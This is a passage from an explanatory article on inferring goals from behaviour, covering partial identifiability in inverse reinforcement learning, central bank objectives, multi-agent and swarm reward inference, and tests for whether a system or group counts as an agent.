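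If we measure utility in millions of dollars, at least three quite different agencies would produce this record.

| Agency | β | Value of A minus value of B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a small preference for A | 1 | $1 million | 1 |
| Careless, with a large preference for A | 0.05 | $20 million | 1 |
| Contrary, with a small preference for B | −1 | −$1 million | 1 |

The contrary agency reliably chooses against its own preference. The formula can represent this with a negative β, and a badly designed procedure could make an organisation behave this way.

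More choices of the same kind make the estimate of the product more precise. After 100 decisions, sampling error alone would leave the estimate anywhere between about 0.6 and 1.5, and after a million it would be very close to the true value. But all three agencies would still fit the data. The reward is only partially identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would narrow the candidates to a set rather than a single reward.

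Observing different choices can narrow the set further. If A costs $1 million more than B, the careful agency will choose A half the time, while the careless one will still choose it 72 per cent of the time. The higher price would also distinguish some contrary agencies. One that dislikes spending as much as the others do, but acts against all its preferences, would choose A 88 per cent of the time. But a contrary agency that wants to waste money will match the careful agency at every price, because it acts against that wish too. To exclude it, the observer has to assume that the agency would rather save money than waste it. That is almost certainly true, but the observer didn't learn it from the agency's choices.

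### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Under the strict model, a constant reward explains any behaviour, because every action is optimal when all actions earn the same reward. The revealed-preference test ruled out such goals from the start. Early IRL methods instead looked for the reward under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse systems that take every action tied for best at least some of the time. If such a system never takes some action, it must rank that action lower, so the reward can't be constant. The noisy model also excludes a constant reward here, because under that reward the agency would choose A half the time, not 73 per cent of the time.

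A less obvious ambiguity appears when decisions follow one another. Give each state s of the system and its surroundings any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that it never changes which policy is optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change to the rewards with this guarantee is multiplying them all by a positive number.

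For example, a road project has three states, Proposed, Surveyed and Built, and ends once the road is built. From Proposed, the agency can commission a survey or build at once. From Surveyed, it can build or wait a year. The discount factor is 0.9. Surveyed has a potential of 10, and the other two states have a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
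| Survey the proposed road | −2 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 7 |
| Build without a survey | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Build after a survey | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Wait after a survey | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

With the original reward, surveying and then building is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, and building at once is worth 6. With the shaped reward, the values are 7 + 0.9 × 0 = 7 and 6. After the survey, building is worth one point more than waiting a year and then building under either reward. We would still say that one agency puts up with surveys because it wants good roads, while the other enjoys surveys and gets nothing out of building the road afterwards. We could never tell them apart by watching them choose, even if they sometimes made mistakes, because shaping leaves the differences in value between the options unchanged.

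We can still learn more from the noisy model than from the strict one. If an agency always chooses A, the difference in utility between A and the alternative could be any positive number. If it chooses A 73 per cent of the time and we know β, we can calculate the difference. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy choices with a known β determine the reward except for potential shaping and for changes that leave the average reward of each action the same. A perfectly optimal policy is consistent with many more rewards. The advantage of the noisy model depends on the mistakes following its formula, and Skalse and colleagues point out that people's behaviour seldom fits either model perfectly.

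### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the contrary agency is simple enough that we can't reject it as a needlessly complicated explanation. They assume that the observer knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to divide this policy into a goal and a rationality model, which they call a planner. They allow any rationality model, however odd, so every goal fits the policy, because for each goal there is a model that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour.

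Simplicity is the usual way out of such problems, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the model together. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very short:

- a goal that scores everything zero, and a model that produces the observed behaviour whatever the goal;
- a goal that gives one point for doing whatever the person in fact does, and a model that takes the most points on offer at each step;
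- a goal that takes away a point for doing whatever the person in fact does, and a model that seeks the lowest score.

Each of these pairs needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines. Any sensible pair also has to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter. Reversing the sensible pair gives the opposite goal and a model in which the system pursues the opposite of its goal. This adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish the reversed pair from the original.

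These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones. They point out that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and that a full account of human irrationality would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as rational and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them, which makes a short formula for sensible goals unlikely. The case against simplicity doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the reversed pair is enough to show that simplicity alone can't reveal the goal.

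Unlike the supposed desire of Dennett's lectern, the absurd pairs make new predictions, and these are as good as the sensible pair's because the absurd pairs' programs contain the whole policy. The absurd pairs are useless because nobody could learn from them how to help. A consultant who believed that the highway agency's goal scored everything zero would have no basis for recommending a route, and one who believed in the reversed goal would recommend the worst one.

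Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. These assumptions may be less reliable for an agency or an ant colony than for a person. But a committee's voting rule is often written down, and it provides evidence about the committee's mechanism that its choices alone don't. Anyone who knows how the votes turn into a decision can exclude many strange rationality models.

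### Small errors in the rationality model

In practice, the observer's model will be sensible but slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate studied how wrong the standard models can be before they give the wrong reward. They found that some kinds of error are tolerable, but even a small mistake about the discount factor, or about what each action leads to, can make the inferred reward very wrong.

The road project shows why the discount factor matters so much. If Surveyed has a potential of −200 instead of 10, the rewards become −182 for a survey, 210 for building afterwards, and 6 for building at once. At a discount factor of 0.9, surveying and then building is still worth −182 + 0.9 × 210 = 7, so an agency with these rewards would survey. If an observer wrongly thinks that the agency's discount factor is 0.89, the observer will calculate that, with these rewards, surveying and then building is worth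 only 4.9, less than the 6 for building at once. On seeing the agency commission a survey, the observer will reject these rewards as the agency's goal, even though they are its true rewards.

More realistic models can help. Researchers have built IRL methods for people who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and for people who dislike risk. Skalse and Abate report that an experimental comparison by Chan and colleagues found large errors with the wrong model and smaller ones as the model improved. Others have tried to learn the rationality model from data before inferring the reward, but ran into significant practical difficulties. No model of a person or an organisation is likely to be exactly right, so repeating the inference with slightly different discount factors is a useful check on whether the result changes.

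### When the ambiguity does no harm

Often nobody needs to know the exact reward. Both the careful and the careless agency prefer A to B at the same price, so a consultant who recommends A will be right for either. The two rewards in the road project's table also lead to the same recommended actions. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and Abate confirm that this condition holds for the standard models when someone uses the inferred reward to choose actions in the environment where the observations were made.

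This answers the worry about potential shaping well, but it doesn't help with the contrary agency, because it assumes that the observer has the right rationality model. The consultant's recommendation of A would serve the careful agency, but the contrary agency would have been better off with B.

An objective inferred from past choices can also fail to predict new ones when the environment changes. Suppose the agency chooses between a tunnel, which has an even chance of opening late, and a surface road that is always worth 2 points. One possible goal gives the tunnel 10 points if it opens on time and −4 if it is late. Another gives it 0 points if it opens on time and 6 if it is late, perhaps because delays keep the agency's engineers employed. The tunnel averages 3 points under either goal, so both predict that the agency will choose it. Then a better contractor raises the chance of opening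 on time to 90 per cent. The tunnel now averages 8.6 points under the first goal and 0.6 under the second, so the first still favours the tunnel but the second favours the surface road.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem has almost no limit. For any set of actions whose consequences have changed, and any average rewards we assign to them, some reward function fits all the old behaviour perfectly and gives exactly those averages in the new environment. The result requires that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself, as it does for the tunnel. We can address the problem by observing the system in several environments. If we know β, the agency's choices with the old contractor and with the new one give us two equations, enough to work out how much it values a tunnel that opens on time and one that opens late.

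If collecting more data is impossible, the observer can still work out how large a loss the ambiguity might cause. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise most existing methods because they pick one reward that fits and treat it as the true one. They suggest choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit.

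Suppose that A now costs $10 million more than B, and someone has to choose for an agency without knowing whether it is the careful or the careless one. Choosing A wastes $9 million if the agency is careful, because A is worth only $1 million more to it. Choosing B loses $10 million if the agency is careless. If no compromise between A and B is possible, A is the safer choice, with a possible loss of $9 million. Lazzati and Metelli use this worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the decision. If $9 million is too much to risk, the chooser needs to see what the agency chooses at another price before deciding.

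### What a central bank responds to and what it wants

Even a precise account of what an agency reacts to can leave its goal unclear. Dennis (2002) explains the problem in *Inferring Policy Objectives from Policy Actions*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco letter, using the US central bank's interest rate decisions. The economist John Taylor had found that a simple rule described these decisions reasonably well between 1987 and 1992. Under this rule, the Federal Reserve raised its rate by 1.5 points for each percentage point of inflation above 2 per cent, and by half a point for each percentage point of output above its trend.

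It would be natural to conclude that the Fed wanted to keep output near its trend as well as inflation near 2 per cent. But high output today can lead to higher inflation later, so a bank that cared only about inflation would also react to output. To see this, suppose, with invented figures, that

next year's inflation = this year's inflation + 0.4 × output gap − 0.8 × rise in interest rate

where the output gap is how far output is above its trend. A bank that wants next year's inflation to be exactly 2 per cent must then choose

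rise in interest rate = 1.25 × (this year's inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

A central bank whose only goal is to control inflation can still adjust its interest rate by half a point for each percentage point of the output gap, as in Taylor's rule, because output helps it forecast inflation. Its response to output therefore doesn't show that output is one of its goals. The same doubt applies to the political factors in McFadden's study. If a highway agency favours the districts of powerful legislators, it may want to please them, or it may want the money they control to build better roads elsewhere.

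If high output stops leading to inflation, a bank that cares only about inflation will ignore the output gap, while one that also cares about output will still react to it. An observer who can't wait for this to happen needs a model of the economy to predict how strongly an inflation-only bank would respond to output. Any difference between that prediction and the bank's actual response is evidence that output is also a target.

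Dennis made this kind of estimate for the period from 1982 to mid-2000. He used an existing model of the US economy and assumed that the Fed wanted to minimise a sum of squared misses. With his estimates, the sum is

(inflation − 1.4)² + 2.2 × (output gap)² + 3.4 × (change in interest rate)²

According to this formula, the Fed aimed for inflation of 1.4 per cent and disliked a one-point output gap about as much as missing its inflation target by one and a half points. It also disliked changing interest rates abruptly. Despite Dennis's warning about output, his estimate gives it substantial weight as a target in its own right.

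The Fed's statements support this less clearly. From January 2000, the Fed regularly named both price stability and sustainable growth as long-run goals in them. Dennis thinks these are largely the same goal in earlier statements, which present low inflation as the way to achieve growth. But he notes that the statements leave open whether the Fed would trade inflation against output in the short run, and his estimate suggests that it would. Transcripts of the committee's meetings can provide a separate check on this.

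His estimate depends on the economic model, and he says a different model would probably give different numbers. If the model understates how strongly output affects inflation, for example, some of the Fed's concern about inflation will be counted as concern about output. The heavy weight on small interest-rate changes could be a similar error. A central bank that was unsure about the state of the economy might move slowly out of caution, but in a model without that uncertainty, it would appear to want slow changes for their own sake. The squared terms also assume that the Fed dislikes high and low output equally, which it may not.

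Dennis also assumed a constant inflation target. Leigh, in *Estimating the Revealed Inflation Target*, instead allowed the target in a Taylor-type rule to drift over time. He estimated that it was near 3 per cent in the early 1980s, stayed close to actual inflation of 3 to 4 per cent later in the decade, and fell only after the recession of 1990–91 had brought inflation down to between 1 and 2 per cent. His statistical tests favoured a changing target. Leigh interprets this to mean that the Fed waited for recessions to lower inflation and then preserved the reductions, whereas a constant target of 1.4 per cent implies that it was trying to lower inflation throughout. A drifting target can fit past decisions more easily, so the fairest comparison is how well each version predicts interest rates in years that neither economist used for estimation.

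## Separating the members' goals from the group's goal

A highway agency or a central bank can often look like a single decision-maker, but treating a group as one can lead to inferring a goal that none of its members has. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is the first player's payoff.

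| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both defect and get 1 point each. An observer who treats the pair as one agent choosing a cell of the table will see that it could get a total of 6, 5, 5 or 2 points and chooses 2 every time. The observer will conclude that the pair wants the lowest possible total, which neither player wants.

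This mistake leads to bad predictions. An agent that wanted a low total would refuse a contract that imposed a 3-point fine for defecting, but these players would sign it and then cooperate.

### Explaining every member's choices at once

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning looks for a separate reward function for each member. Together, the rewards must make the members' policies an equilibrium, so that each member's policy is a best response to the others:

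V_i(own policy, others' policies) ≥ V_i(any other policy, others' policies), for every member i

V_i is the total discounted reward that member i can expect. For two players who always defect, the condition requires only that neither would do better by cooperating alone. The true payoffs meet it, because a player gets 1 by defecting and would get 0 by cooperating alone. A shared goal of keeping the total payoff low also meets it, because cooperating alone would raise the total from 2 to 5. The method therefore adds the true payoffs to the list of candidates but does not rule out the shared goal.

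The condition also doesn't cover what happens when both players cooperate. If defecting against a cooperator earned 2 points instead of 5, mutual defection would still be an equilibrium, but so would mutual cooperation. An observer who has seen only defection can't tell the two games apart, even though players in the changed game need only trust each other to reach mutual cooperation, while players in the original need something like the fine. A single agent's optimal policies are all equally good by its own standard, but when there are several agents, one equilibrium can be worse for everybody than another.

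Cooperation is just as ambiguous. Suppose the pair plays the original game repeatedly and always cooperates. The players may care about each other. If each values the other's points at least two-thirds as much as their own, neither gains by defecting. Or they may be selfish and expect a single defection to end cooperation for good. In that case, with a discount factor of 0.5, cooperating forever is worth 6 points, the same as taking 5 now and 1 in every later round, so any more patient player will cooperate. Announcing the last round in advance would help to separate the two explanations, because selfish players would defect in it.

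### How many rewards fit an equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the feasible reward set, which contains the rewards that pass the equilibrium condition. Their main example is a stag hunt. Two hunters get 3 points each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. An observer who sees both hunt stag learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The feasible set therefore includes rewards under which stag is always the better choice, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. It also includes rewards that create new equilibria, in which one hunts stag and the other hare. Anyone who used these rewards to predict the hunters' behaviour elsewhere could expect outcomes that the real game rules out.

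To require rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the original game, the observer would have to know all the equilibria, and finding even one can take too much computation. Freihaut and Ramponi instead assume noisy choices. In a quantal response equilibrium, each member follows the noisy-choice formula and scores every action by its average reward, given how the others actually behave. In their example, one hunter has a β of 0.5 and hunts stag 78 per cent of the time, while the other has a β of 1 and does so 89 per cent of the time. If the observer knows both values of β and knows that the hunters face the same payoffs, it can calculate from these frequencies that hunting stag is worth 3 points more than hunting hare when the other hunter hunts stag, and 1 point less when the other hunts hare. The observer still can't determine the payoffs, only these differences. If the hunters were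 equally noisy, both would hunt stag equally often, and their frequencies would give only one equation, which isn't enough to find both differences.

Freihaut and Ramponi want noise in the members' choices to leave only one equilibrium, so that the observer needn't ask why the members settled on that one rather than another. In a stag hunt, this works only if the choices are noisy enough. If both hunters have a β of 5, there is still one equilibrium in which they nearly always hunt stag and another in which they hunt hare more than 99 per cent of the time.

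Even with a single equilibrium, a member's choices reveal only how good each action is on average over what the others do. If two members have five actions each, each member has 25 rewards, one for each pair of actions, but only five such averages. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the choices determine the rewards up to a constant in one special case, where the two players' interests are strictly opposed and each reward is the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. This excludes both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

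Other researchers have changed what they try to recover. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions for a unique answer in competitive games and a method for finding the whole feasible set when those conditions don't hold. *DIML* (2026) looks for the shared rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, which could suit an auction or a bonus scheme. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward that leads members to respond to each other roughly as they would under the true one, though observing a single fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even for that.

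### Watching members in different company

A natural remedy is to watch the same member with different partners or rivals. Suppose an airline earns 10 on a route when its rival stays away and 2 when the rival flies. If the rival flies half the time, the airline earns 6 on average and behaves like one that earns 6 whatever the rival does. If the rival starts flying three-quarters of the time, the first airline's average falls to 4 while the second's stays at 6, so the two may behave differently.

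In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) calculated how much variation an observer needs to identify the players' payoffs. In a market with two states and two firms, each with two actions, an observer who knows nothing else about a firm's payoffs must see it face at least three different policies from its rival. The observer also needs to see two different sets of rules for how the market changes, because otherwise potential shaping leaves the rewards ambiguous. If the policies differ only slightly, the observer needs more data. In the simplest case, differences one-tenth as large require about a hundred times as much data.

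Real markets may not vary enough. Liu and Lin studied 241 American air routes served by both American and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, so the data contain few cases of American operating without it. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs had a range of uncertainty almost six times as wide as the whole range of behaviour in the data. Narrowing the uncertainty to the width of that range would take roughly 35 times as much information.

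Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, used changes of partner to separate what members want for themselves from how they feel about others. In their model, member i of a group of n acts on the reward

R_i = r_i + λ_i × (average of the other members' own rewards)

where r_i is the member's own reward and λ_i its altruism. A selfish member has a λ of 0, and one that wants to harm the others has a negative λ. A single group leaves the members' own rewards ambiguous even if the observer knows every λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that the ambiguity almost disappears if the observer sees each member in two groups whose other members behave differently enough. With unlimited data and a known level of noise, the observer can then recover altruism exactly and each member's own reward up to a constant.

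They tested this in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef got points for cooking, another for delivering dishes, and the third for both. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, recordings of all three pairs gave errors of 0.008 in estimating altruism and 0.016 in estimating the chefs' own rewards. The same number of recordings of only one pair gave errors of 0.076 and 0.225. Separating altruism from a chef's own rewards matters because an AI partner that mistakes a chef's spite for a preference can end up working against that chef.

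Villin and Dimitrakakis used the same model to simulate the chefs and to interpret their behaviour, which made the test easier than one in a real kitchen would be. The model also assumes that each member is equally altruistic towards everyone. A chef who blocks only those who blocked him earlier doesn't fit this assumption, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can distinguish kindness from fear of retaliation.

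### Working out who is cooperating

People often recognise a team after seeing very little of what it does. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of this ability, which takes the rewards as known and infers who is working with whom. The paper uses a stag hunt on a grid with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 point to whoever catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, shared among the hunters who catch it, but at least two hunters must enter its square at the same moment to catch it.

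The model combines two kinds of planning. A hunter who plans alone predicts the others' moves and chooses the best response. Hunters who plan jointly choose moves as though one agent controlled the whole team and wanted the highest total score. The model can therefore represent, for example, one hunter responding to a team formed by the other two. It starts by treating every such arrangement as equally likely. After each move, it raises the probability of arrangements under which that move was a good choice, again using the noisy-choice formula.

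Shum and colleagues showed nine scenes to 37 people, a few moves at a time, and asked them to rate whether each pair of hunters was cooperating. The model's estimates closely followed the 81 average ratings. A single move was often enough to reveal a team. In one scene, two hunters seemed about to corner a stag until one went for a hare, and the model's estimate of the probability that they were a team quickly fell. People's ratings were generally less certain than the model's estimates, but in one scene people recognised a team sooner. Giving cooperation a higher starting probability in the model brought its estimates closer to people's ratings.

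The participants also predicted the hunters' next moves. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at more than 0.7 across 216 data points, and a model without joint planning did worse. These comparisons measure agreement with people, who may be wrong about real teams. The model also doesn't explain why a team cooperates. Shum and colleagues point out that hunters may cooperate to protect their reputations or simply because they are helpful, and the model represents both as joint planning.

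### One reward for a whole swarm

Considering every possible team is impractical in a swarm of hundreds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2017) simplifies the problem by assuming that all members are interchangeable and respond only to what they can observe nearby, so they share one local reward function and one policy. The paper proves that members who observe the same thing have the same expected future reward if the starting conditions favour none of them. This makes it possible to adapt single-agent methods to swarms.

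The calculation starts with a guess at the reward, written as a weighted sum of things a member can observe. A simulated swarm then learns to score well on it. At first, half the members try random actions while the rest take the best action found so far, and all pool their experience. The aim is a policy that is each member's best response when everyone else uses it too. The program then compares the simulated members' average observations with those of the recorded swarm's members. It adjusts the weights so that the recorded swarm outscores the simulated ones by as wide a margin as possible, then repeats with the new reward. Šošić and colleagues could not prove that the learning step always settles on a policy, but it did in all their simulations.

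They tried the method on two models from physics:

- In the Vicsek model, 200 particles moved at constant speed and kept turning towards the average direction of their neighbours, with some random error. The recovered reward was high when a particle faced the same way as its neighbours and low when it didn't.
- In the Ising model, each cell of a 100 × 100 grid was either up or down and adopted the majority state of its 24 nearest neighbours. The recovered reward favoured agreement with the neighbours. It was neutral when a cell disagreed with nearly all of them, which makes sense because such a cell can reach near-total agreement by switching.

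In both cases, simulated swarms trained on the recovered reward became almost as well aligned as the originals. They did better than swarms trained on a simple hand-written reward or on a reward recovered when the program estimated its averages from a single member.

### Why the local reward is not yet the swarm's goal

A reward that reproduces a pattern need not be a goal the members pursue. Particles in the Vicsek model follow a fixed turning rule, and Šošić and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no true reward to compare with the one they inferred.

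The group may also fail to produce the outcome that the local reward seems to favour. Suppose the left half of the Ising grid is up and the right half is down. Away from the grid's edges, a cell on the border between the halves agrees with 14 of its 24 neighbours, so it doesn't change, and the grid stays divided. Someone who assumed that the grid's goal was uniformity would predict the wrong outcome, even though every cell follows the majority around it.

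Quite different rewards can produce the same pattern. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026) trained simulated foragers and rewarded them only for finding food. The foragers couldn't see food, but they could see whether others nearby had just found some. Those with short sight searched as if alone, while those with longer sight wandered until they saw a successful forager and then ran straight towards it, which made the population cluster. If an observer recorded only the distances between foragers, the swarm method would probably recover a reward for staying close together.

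Changing how food runs out would expose the mistake. In the original setting, food that one forager had taken stayed available to the others. When Muñoz-Gil and colleagues made it disappear for everyone for a while, the foragers clustered only at considerably longer sight ranges. Foragers that liked company would have had no reason to change. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) describes a similar result from simulated predators and prey, which developed collective behaviour with survival as their only reward.

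Studies of real animals face the same difficulty. *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (Islam, 2026) proposes a way to estimate from GPS tracks how each pigeon weighs staying on course behind a leader against the effort of accelerating. Islam identifies each pigeon's leader from earlier research and assumes that the pigeon tries to copy the leader's path after a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The method would also find weights for a pigeon that ignored the bird ahead and was flying home by the same route.

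### Populations that respond to their own average

In very large populations, each member may respond to what the population is doing overall rather than to particular neighbours. Economists and engineers model this as a mean-field game. In equilibrium, each member's policy is optimal given how the population is distributed across states, and those policies together produce that distribution.

In an invented example, computer owners decide whether to install a £30 security patch. An infection costs £100, and an unpatched computer's chance of infection is half the share of owners who are unpatched. If 60 per cent are unpatched, the chance is 30 per cent and the expected loss is £30, so nobody gains by switching. Owners would be better off on average if only 30 per cent were unpatched, but selfish owners ignore the protection that their patches give to others. An observer who treats the population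 as one agent minimising total cost will conclude that an infection costs only £50, because the total would then be lowest with 60 per cent unpatched.

Inverse methods for mean-field games try to recover the individual owner's reward instead. This is hard because each new guess at the reward changes the policy, which changes the population, which changes the best policy again. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) describes a method that avoids this loop by using the observed population distribution in place of the one each guess would produce. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, also take the observed distribution as given, then look for the most varied policy that keeps the population unchanged and matches its average behaviour. In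 simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the original ones.

Alkır and colleagues note that an earlier method, which reduced the population to one agent, works only if all the members share a reward. Some populations do cooperate, and *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) presents a method for those that pursue the best result for everyone. The investigator therefore has to know whether the members are selfish or cooperative. In the patch example, selfish owners who lose £100 from an infection leave the same share of computers unpatched as cooperative owners who lose £50, even if the price of the patch changes. An outside threat that added 10 percentage points to every unpatched computer's risk would distinguish the two groups, because the unpatched share would fall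 to 40 per cent among the selfish owners and 50 per cent among the cooperative ones.

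## Deciding whether a group can be modelled as one agent

An observer who treats a group as one agent has to infer only one goal, instead of one for every member. This works for computer owners who cooperate, but if the owners are selfish, it gives the wrong cost for an infection. The observer therefore needs a way to check whether one agent is a good model of the group. The method below builds on earlier tests for single systems, such as a mouse, a thermostat or a program.

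### Tests for a single system

One test compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available step towards it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, consider many explanations of each kind and calculate how probable the observed behaviour is, on average, under each kind. If both kinds start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

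P(agent) = P(behaviour if agent) / (P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device))

They illustrate this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. If it is a device, it reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, and if it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons. Suppose the triangle is already moving right and takes ten more steps in that direction, which bring it to the red balloon and no closer to the others. By their formulas, this path has a probability of about 0.023 under the agent explanations and 0.0011 under the device explanations, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 95 per cent. If it goes through the balloon and continues straight for another ten steps, the device explanation becomes much more probable than the agent explanation.

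Whether it helps to model a system as an agent depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who knows Newton's laws gains nothing by supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. But "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo than a list of the network's weights.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system does. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

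One example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on its right 90 per cent of the time and on its left otherwise. The mouse moves the way it intends 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Aiming right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and aiming left 30 per cent. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, these figures swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should start aiming left, while one that aims right out of habit will keep aiming right. The change has to last for many trials so that the mouse has a chance to notice it and adapt.

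By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy usually doesn't.

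### Measuring how well a goal predicts

Both of these tests are for deciding whether something is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it is optimising a goal U than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the measure uses the noisy-choice formula with the value of β that predicts best, so a system that often makes mistakes can still score above zero.

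Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The noisy-choice formula matches the mouse's behaviour when β is 0.69. An observer who uses it gives the mouse's actual move a probability of 0.8 in four cases out of five and 0.2 in the fifth, while an observer who guesses always gives it 0.5. The score is the difference between the average logarithms of these probabilities:

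(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score measures how much evidence each move provides. A total of 3.9 over 20 typical moves means the moves are about 47 times as probable if the mouse wants cheese as if it moves at random.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β makes up for it. A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because the best β can be negative. An observer therefore can't tell from the score whether a system pursues an outcome or avoids it, but can tell from the sign of β by assuming the system doesn't act against its own goals.

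MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues' method needs someone to label which variables are rules that could change. The same mouse can be drawn with or without such labels, and the method finds an agent only in the labelled version. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure avoids this problem but describes behaviour only under the conditions in which that behaviour was observed. They suggest that applying the measure to behaviour under interventions might help, but leave this to future work.

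### One model of the members and one of the group

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend this line of work to groups. They are concerned that simple AI systems might accidentally form a collective agent with abilities and goals that none of them has alone. Their method compares a low-level causal model, which includes every member, with a high-level one, which treats the group as a single agent.

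Each model has object variables, which represent what happens, such as how each member votes and which project wins. It also has mechanism variables, which represent the rules behind these events, such as how each member weighs cost against households. An intervention on a mechanism changes a rule and lets everyone adapt, as in the example of the mouse on ice.

The town's grant committee shows how the two models fit together. The low-level model has three members, who subtract zero, three and one points for each thousand pounds of cost. The high-level model has one decision-maker with a single cost weight. Two mappings connect them:

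- The value mapping, τ, translates what happens. It turns three votes into one winning project.
- The intervention mapping, ω, translates changes to the rules. It turns the members' three cost weights into the middle one.

If someone who subtracts two and a half points replaces the third member, ω changes the high-level weight from 1 to 2.5. Both models then predict that the playground will beat the library van. Jørgensen and colleagues require this kind of agreement for every intervention y that ω can translate:

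outcomes of the low-level model under y, translated by τ = outcomes of the high-level model under ω(y)

"Outcomes" here means the probabilities of everything the high-level model describes. These probabilities must match in the two models even when there is no intervention. If this requirement holds, the high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one. It is a strong abstraction if every possible intervention on the high-level model also corresponds to at least one intervention on the low-level model.

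The high-level model has to leave some things out. For example, a high-level model with one shared price can't represent a case where only the second member hears that the clinic has become cheaper, although the low-level model can. If the members start to disagree about several things at once, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no mapping to a single score can work.

### Ruling out a collective agent

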